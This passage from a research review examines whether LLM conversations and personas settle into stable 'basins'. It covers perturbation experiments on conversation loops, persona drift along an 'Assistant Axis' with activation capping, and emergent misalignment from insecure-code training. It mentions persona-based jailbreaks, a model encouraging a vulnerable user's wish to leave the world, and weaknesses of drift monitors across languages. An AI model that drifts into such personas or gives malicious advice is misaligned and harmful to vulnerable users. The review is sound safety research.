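But two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling. With only two clusters, that rate would arise if 77% of runs ended in one and 23% in the other. At the supposed half-effect dose of 40 tokens, the injection therefore adds only about 15 percentage points to the chance rate. Raw switching levelled off near 67%, and the largest effect above chance was 32 points, at 400 tokens.

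Two stricter measures count only runs that the injection moved out of their original cluster. The first asks whether the run was still outside that cluster at the end, and the second whether it was still in the particular cluster it had moved to. The results depended strongly on how much of the text the loop kept:

| Measure | Last 12,000 characters kept | Full history kept |
|---|---|---|
| Still outside the original cluster | 36% at 400 tokens | About 50% at 400 tokens, 75–80% at 1,500 |
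| Still in the new cluster | About 16% at 5 to 400 tokens | 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000, 41% at 3,000 |

Lasting escape required a large injection of text that stayed in the context. In the loop with limited memory, the injected text usually dropped out before the end. If each step adds 600 characters, text leaves a 12,000-character window after about 20 steps. A loop with a full history keeps the injected text, so the injection's lasting effect may come from the model still reading that text rather than from crossing into another basin.

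The content mattered too. At high doses, joining several different passages kept 74–79% of runs outside their original cluster, while repeating one passage to the same length kept only 54–58% outside. Kaplanski suggests that repetition makes it easier for the model to recover, but the experiment doesn't show how.

Kaplanski tested whether the dip at 2,000 tokens in the table means that large disturbances push a loop past one basin and into another. About half of the dip arose because the new cluster was recorded at the moment of injection, when it mostly reflected the injected text. When the loops ran for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73% and was no longer clearly different from zero.

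Nearly every injection into a replace loop caused a switch, because the injected text became the entire next state and so restarted the loop from a different point. This made replace loops look easier to redirect than they were. When the injection was included in the model's input for one step but not stored as the next state, switching fell to between 12% and 32%. The same change reduced switching in append loops by only 14 to 34 percentage points.

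These results are better evidence of temporary stability than of permanent basins. At high doses with full history, about 96% of runs left their original cluster but only 75–80% were outside it at the end, so some loops did recover after a disturbance. But the clusters partly reflect the choice of sorting method, which divides the data into groups whether or not there are natural boundaries. A return to the same cluster is also a much weaker result than a Hopfield network's return to the same pattern.

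### A formula for when a conversation turns bad

All of these studies measure only the text of the conversations. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, try to connect a conversation's long-run behavior to attention inside the model. They derive a formula for how many good outputs a model will produce before it starts producing bad ones, such as agreeing that the Earth is flat.

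The derivation uses a single attention head and represents each piece of text by one vector. The earlier parts of the conversation are $P_1, P_2, \dots$, a typical good output is $B$, and a typical bad output is $D$. At each step, the head averages the vectors so far, weighted by how well they match the last output. The next output is $B$ or $D$, whichever has the higher dot product with this average. Setting the two dot products equal gives the tipping point:

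$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B / T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B / T}}$$

The number $T$ controls how selective the attention is, and the result is rounded up. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favors good output. The denominator measures how much each new good output shifts the balance toward a bad one. Good output can have this effect if $D$ is a longer vector than $B$ and points in a similar direction.

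Earlier messages can delay the tipping point or bring it forward. In the paper's two-dimensional example, $B = (0.8, 0)$ and $D = (0.9, 0.5)$, so $B \cdot B$ is 0.64 and $B \cdot D$ is 0.72. The conversation consists of the question $(0.4, -0.3)$, two other messages, and the question again. With $T = 1$, the model produces one good output before tipping if both messages are $(0.2, 0.2)$, and four if both are $(-0.2, -0.2)$.

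The formula cannot predict delayed tipping when Johnson and Huo apply it to real models, because they first scale all the vectors to length one. Then $B \cdot B$ is 1 and $B \cdot D$ is smaller, so each good output makes further good outputs more likely. The formula still gives a positive number if the prompt favors bad output, but that number is how many good outputs it would take to tip the balance back toward good ones.

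This affects one of the paper's main successes. For the prompt "Are vaccines dangerous?", GPT-2's vectors favored the harmful category from the start, so the model should have tipped immediately. But the formula gave $n^* = 4$, and the researchers count the model's initially safe answer as confirmation of the predicted delay.

They also tested a simpler prediction, that a model tips toward bad output if the prompt's vector has a higher dot product with $D$ than with $B$. The test used six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. All six gave the predicted sign for questions about vaccines and a flat Earth, but only three did for the question of whether it is fun to hurt people. Most of the confidence intervals for individual models included zero.

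Even the successful cases can be explained without competing basins. Each category vector is the average of six phrases, so the test measures whether a question resembles one set of phrases more than another. "Is the Earth flat?" shares a word with the false answer, and that overlap alone could produce the result. Comparing the test with word overlap or an ordinary probe would show whether the theory adds anything.

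The evidence from larger models is indirect. Johnson and Huo cite a study in which ChatGPT-4o gave harmful answers to 53% of 1,200 requests, at rates that varied by subject. They argue that this fits the formula, but they had no access to the model's vectors, so they could not calculate it. The explicit formula also omits feed-forward layers, although these strongly affect how activations move in trained models.

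### The search for an internal cause

No study has yet identified what inside a transformer makes conversations settle into the same patterns. The most specific candidate is copying by induction heads. The more often a phrase has occurred, the more these heads have to copy, and each copy adds another occurrence. This could keep a conversation near its established themes.

Kong and colleagues looked for this effect by replaying transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In 759 cases where an induction head could continue an earlier sequence, the next token of that sequence had a logit 3.9 higher on average than comparable alternatives, which makes it about 50 times as likely. That token was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases. The heads' tendency to retrieve earlier sequences also grew slightly as conversations went on.

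This shows that the model favors repeating earlier text, but not that the repetition keeps the conversation's meaning in a narrow range. The transcript becomes more repetitive, which would give the heads more to copy even if something else caused the narrowing. The study's one direct change to activations reduced the model's tendency to comply with others by 58%, but the conversations still narrowed.

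A direct test would mask the induction heads during the conversation and compare the result with masking other heads. If the endpoint changed while the text stayed coherent, the induction heads would be part of the cause. The same test could be run on the bliss pattern in an open-weight model that shows it. Masking would start before the pattern appears in some runs and after it appears in others, because the mechanism that leads a conversation into a pattern may differ from the one that keeps it there.

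## Persona collapse and the stability of a model's character

A persona is the character that a language model plays. A prompt can assign one, such as a retired nurse from Ohio, and a chatbot has a default persona, the helpful Assistant, which it acquires when its developer trains it for conversation. If long conversations settle into certain themes, the character speaking in them might settle too. Several papers from 2026 report "persona collapse", but they use the term for different failures. In one, a model plays a thousand different people who turn out too much alike. In another, a companion chatbot loses the role it started with. In a third, training on harmful material makes a model's characters cruder and less consistent.

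### A simulated crowd with too little variety

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which only works if the simulated people differ as much as real ones do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,144 personas, each a combination of 26 attributes such as age, country, political views and hobbies. Eight models answered a 44-question personality test as each persona. For comparison, the team used the answers of 2,058 Americans.

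Each set of answers is a point in a space of 44 dimensions. The team measured the cloud of points in three ways:

- Coverage draws a ball around each human, reaching to that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbor, and counts the share of balls that contain a simulated person.
- Uniformity compares the gaps between simulated people with the gaps between random locations and the nearest simulated person. It is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 when the points form tight clusters.
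- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions neighboring points differ. Points along a line score about 1.

| Respondents | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

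The last two models specialize in role-play. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her produced enough variety that it would have ranked first on a single diversity score, but very little of that variety resembled anyone in the human sample.

The human coverage of 1.00 is automatic, because the human sample is compared with itself. If each ball reaches to the fifth-nearest neighbor, a common choice, a new sample of 1,144 people from the same population would score about 0.89. Qwen3-4B is therefore closer to human coverage than it appears in the table, although its complexity is only half the human value.

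The prompts may also cause some of the clustering. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each of five traits, which allows only 243 combinations, so a model that followed these labels closely would produce clusters. Xiao and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, and its answers still seemed to split into separate clusters. This suggests that the labels don't fully explain the clustering, but the evidence is a type of two-dimensional plot that distorts distances.

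The models that followed the labels most closely also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by 13.7 standard deviations on average; psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. Further training on role-play lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in Llama and from 0.64 to 0.56 in Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.38 in a related Qwen model. Adding more personas hardly changed the results.

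But the collapse depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on the personality test, had the highest complexity of all eight models on moral questions. So it makes little sense to say a model has collapsed without naming the questions it answered. The study also leaves out the largest commercial models.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) looked for the same loss of variety in the activations. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and other attributes one at a time. For each persona, they averaged the final layer's activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between two personas fell by 59%, from 14.38 to 5.90, as they added attributes, though one would expect richer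 descriptions to move the personas apart.

The drop was smaller before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. It was about 35% in the original Qwen model. In a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 29% before instruction tuning and 55% after.

Distances between personas would shrink somewhat even if the model kept every attribute. If an activation were the average of $n$ unrelated attribute vectors, these distances would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a 42% drop from two attributes to six. They shrank less than that in the original models and more in the tuned ones, so the difference between the models is more informative than the shrinking itself. The personas' behavior also gives some support. When they predicted whether people would engage with companies' social media posts, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time,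 compared with 50.7% for those with detailed customer profiles written by experts.

### Losing a role over time

A companion chatbot plays one character for weeks, so whether that character lasts matters more than variety across many characters. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (2026) defines persona collapse as the loss of an assigned role, along with its boundaries, values or style. The study generated 2,008 conversations with four models, covering 27 personas, nine interaction schedules and three kinds of memory. It tested identity with a 102-item questionnaire and judgments of individual replies, and tested memory of the shared history with another 110 questions.

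No model or memory setting reliably preserved both identity and history. The models answered 44.4% of the history questions correctly and did little better than chance on four-option questions about the user's state. These are failures of memory, though, and a character can forget what it was told without changing. The identity results are harder to summarize because the questionnaire results often conflicted with the judgments of replies, and the scores varied by evaluator. The conversations were also synthetic, whereas *RealCompanion* (2026) includes 65 questions about the companion in real people's conversations.

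*Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed seven models through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The personas gradually lost their knowledge, style and consistency, especially when the model also had a task to complete. Their answers increasingly resembled those of the same model without a persona. Different roles therefore moved toward a common endpoint, which is one thing we would expect from an attractor.

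*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted within eight rounds, possibly because the original instruction received less attention as the text grew. The role description has to compete with everything that follows it, and if its influence fades, the model behaves as it would have without the description. This more ordinary explanation doesn't require the default persona to be an attractor.

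A constant instruction can hold a model's role steady. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in simulated stories and scored how well each character's knowledge, relationships and traits matched its description. With the description in place, average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median run showed no decline. Without it, the characters moved away from the description as the story grew. The instruction is useful in practice, but the high scores aren't evidence that the role would hold without it.

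### The Assistant Axis

The best internal evidence about drift comes from Lu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Ko and Geiping describe this work as a mechanistic account of drift. Lu and colleagues asked three open-weight models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each one. The direction along which the characters differed most ran from roles close to the Assistant, such as a consultant, to fantastical ones, such as a ghost. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles. The dot product of an activation with this axis indicates how strongly the model is acting as the Assistant.

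Graham's *AI "Persona Drift" is a Real Thing* quotes Anthropic's statement that the axis already exists in models without assistant training. These models have no trained chatbot character for the axis to represent, so it probably starts out as a distinction between kinds of people in the training text.

Conversations about coding stayed near the Assistant end, while those with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature moved away from it. In an example that Graham reproduces, Llama 3.3 70B took on the role of a user's romantic partner and went along with the user's wish to leave the world behind.

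To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the activation's position. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is the floor, the rule is

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

If the floor is 5, the rule adds $3v$ to an activation at 2 and leaves an activation at 7 unchanged. The researchers call this activation capping and apply it at several layers. It roughly halved harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training. The models' abilities hardly suffered. Qwen3 32B's score on a set of math problems rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama 3.3 70B's score on a test of emotional intelligence rose from 83.1 to 84.1.

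So the axis is a useful, steerable direction. But the cap holds the activation in place from outside, so we can't infer that the activation was already in a valley of the energy landscape. Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply landed on the axis. If the position mostly follows the input, a conversation can stay at the Assistant end just because the user keeps asking about code.

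The axis also varies across languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built similar directions in languages with large, medium and small amounts of training text. Their cosine similarities with the English Assistant Axis were 0.73, 0.69 and 0.60, respectively. A monitor that uses only the English axis may therefore mismeasure drift in the languages with the least training text, and a floor chosen for English may be wrong for them.

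### Harmful training and the model's cast of characters

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice about everyday life.

One explanation is the persona selection model, which Anthropic set out in 2026. A language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them to be the Assistant. Insecure code is the kind of thing a malicious or subversive character would write, so training on it moves the Assistant toward such a character. The other characters stay intact. OpenAI researchers found support for this in an internal feature that activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature increases the misalignment, and suppressing the feature reduces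 it.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that the training that causes emergent misalignment also damages the model's ability to represent characters and tell them apart. For each of four models, they compared the original with a version trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Each version played 100 personas and answered each of 30 questions about moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

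| Measure | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers of 0 or 5 (19% in the original) | 48% | 73% |
| Average difference from the original's answers, in bits | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| Average change in the consistency of repeated answers | −60% | −75% |

The secure-code column shows that ordinary training already accounts for much of the damage. Consistency here is one divided by the typical spread of repeated answers, so a 75% fall means the spread is four times as large, and a 60% fall means it is two and a half times as large. Harmful training also more often changed an answer by two or more points, so it did more than add small fluctuations.

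A broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, since none of the four models scored clearly lower on a general knowledge test after the insecure training. Three sets of harmful advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports produced smaller effects in the same direction in two Qwen models.

"Collapse" is a confusing word for this result, because the average answers of different personas moved further apart after harmful training, by 70% on the paper's measure. The complaint about simulated crowds was that they lost the rich differences between people. Both findings describe a loss of nuance, since a crowd of caricatures can give extreme answers and still contain few distinct people.

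The case against pure selection depends on activations from Qwen3-235B. Costa and Vicente recorded the residual stream for 1,000 persona prompts and measured how many directions the personas effectively vary along. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, this number is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The measure equals 10 when ten directions have equal variance. Moving every persona by the same amount toward a villain leaves the variances unchanged, so it can't lower the measure. At the final layer, the measure was 10.5% below its original value after insecure training, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point.

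This counts against the simplest version of the selection account, but not every version. Suppose the ten directions each have a variance of 1, and harmful training pulls some personas toward a villain more than others, raising the variance along one direction to 2. The effective number of directions then falls from 10 to 9.3, or about 7%, although the model has lost none of the original differences between personas. The evidence also comes from one training run per condition in one model.

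Costa and Vicente have a better argument from behavior. When the original models played openly toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they answered without a persona, and most rated all the moral values highly. They don't seem to have adopted any of the toxic characters tested, though a different character might fit better. The two accounts are compatible, as Costa and Vicente note. They propose repeating the harmful training with a penalty that preserves each persona's original answers. If the Assistant still turned malicious, selection alone would be enough to cause the change.

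### A common endpoint, a direction and a basin

A common endpoint means that different starting points lead to similar behavior, and a steerable direction means that adding a vector changes the behavior. Neither finding implies a basin, which also requires the behavior to return after a disturbance.

| Finding | What repeats | What the evidence supports | Tests of a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crowds are too alike | Nothing, since each persona answers separately | Similar outputs for different prompts | None |
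| Roles fade in long dialogues | Conversation turns | A common endpoint near the default persona | One partial test |
| Activations drift along the Assistant Axis | Conversation turns | A steerable direction | None, because the cap forces the state back |
| Harmful training blurs personas | Training steps | Less nuance and fewer effective directions | None |

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) is a partial test of how stable a persona is. It uses a fault that left an agent's persona out of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The earlier dialogue still contained the persona, so the study could compare the influence of the system prompt with that of the dialogue. In one exchange, the agent seemed to return to the persona's voice after a direct contradiction.

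The study distinguishes between a persona that the model can still represent and one that it speaks as. An agent may keep describing the character correctly while answering as the default Assistant, so a normal-sounding reply does not prove that the persona has recovered. Tests that score only style or knowledge may therefore miss the collapse. If a persona returns only after someone restores its instructions, those instructions may be entirely responsible for its return.

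A better test would keep the instructions constant, insert a few replies written out of character, and continue with neutral messages from the user. An undisturbed copy of the conversation would be the control, as in Kaplanski's experiments on topics. If the two copies converged again after small insertions but not after large ones, the role would have a basin of measurable size. Researchers could track the activations as well as the text because, as with activation plateaus, a steady output doesn't prove that the state has returned.

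The same procedure would work for the default Assistant. Ko and Geiping mention the idea that without a human partner, a model's character converges to whatever its training reinforced most, which would also explain Claude's spiritual bliss. This idea describes an attractor, but *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda, still lists finding the attractors in the space of personas among its open questions.

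### Characters that change with the weights

All of these tests assume fixed weights, but training changes the weights. A model that returns to the Assistant after any disturbance in conversation might still lose that character after a few hundred steps of training. Activation capping does not protect against this, because training could change what the axis means.

In a small experiment, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on rewards the model chose itself. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which asked about itself, AI risk or moral dilemmas, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any set criteria. For each prompt, training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

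Zhong ran this training 60 times, for 600 steps each, half with a prompt that told the model it could shape itself and half with a plain request for a grade. The runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they all ended somewhat differently. Before training, the model had always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterward, some models claimed human feelings, and others professed love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

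Only differences between the scores of answers in a group affect this kind of training, so if all 16 answers receive a 9, nothing changes. Small accidental preferences can therefore decide the direction of training, and each step changes both the answers and the judge that rewards them. The original character was not stable under this procedure.

The results don't establish that there are 60 attractors, because the runs stopped after 600 steps and nobody disturbed the final weights to see whether training would restore the same character. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. Many of the trained models also answered yes to almost any question, which inflates the number that claimed to be conscious.

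Other kinds of training can repeatedly produce the same persona. *What am I, if not an AI?* trained two small models to stop identifying as language models, without telling them what to be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a wider range of characters, mostly from the rural American working class. At least for Mistral, training had a common endpoint, which probably reflects which characters the model could already produce most easily.

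Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more precise way to study such changes by breaking down a trait's growth during reinforcement learning into the training pressures that cause it. A developer could use this to find out why a character is changing, whether or not the character has a basin.

### What a basin would add to the tools

Describing personas as basins has not yet led to a monitor or intervention beyond those that a direction in activation space already provides. Monitoring drift with the Assistant Axis takes one dot product per activation, and capping needs only the same direction and a threshold. Keeping the role description in the prompt is even simpler, and it was enough in *ANIMASK*.

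Measuring a character's basin could provide an estimate of how much disturbance the character can take before it stops recovering, which a direction does not provide. Two conversations can have the same position on the Assistant Axis while one is about to return to normal and the other is about to drift further. A developer who could tell them apart would know when to step in. A monitor based on this measurement would be worth using only if it predicted later behavior better than the current position on the axis, the recent trend in that position, and a second model that reads the transcript.
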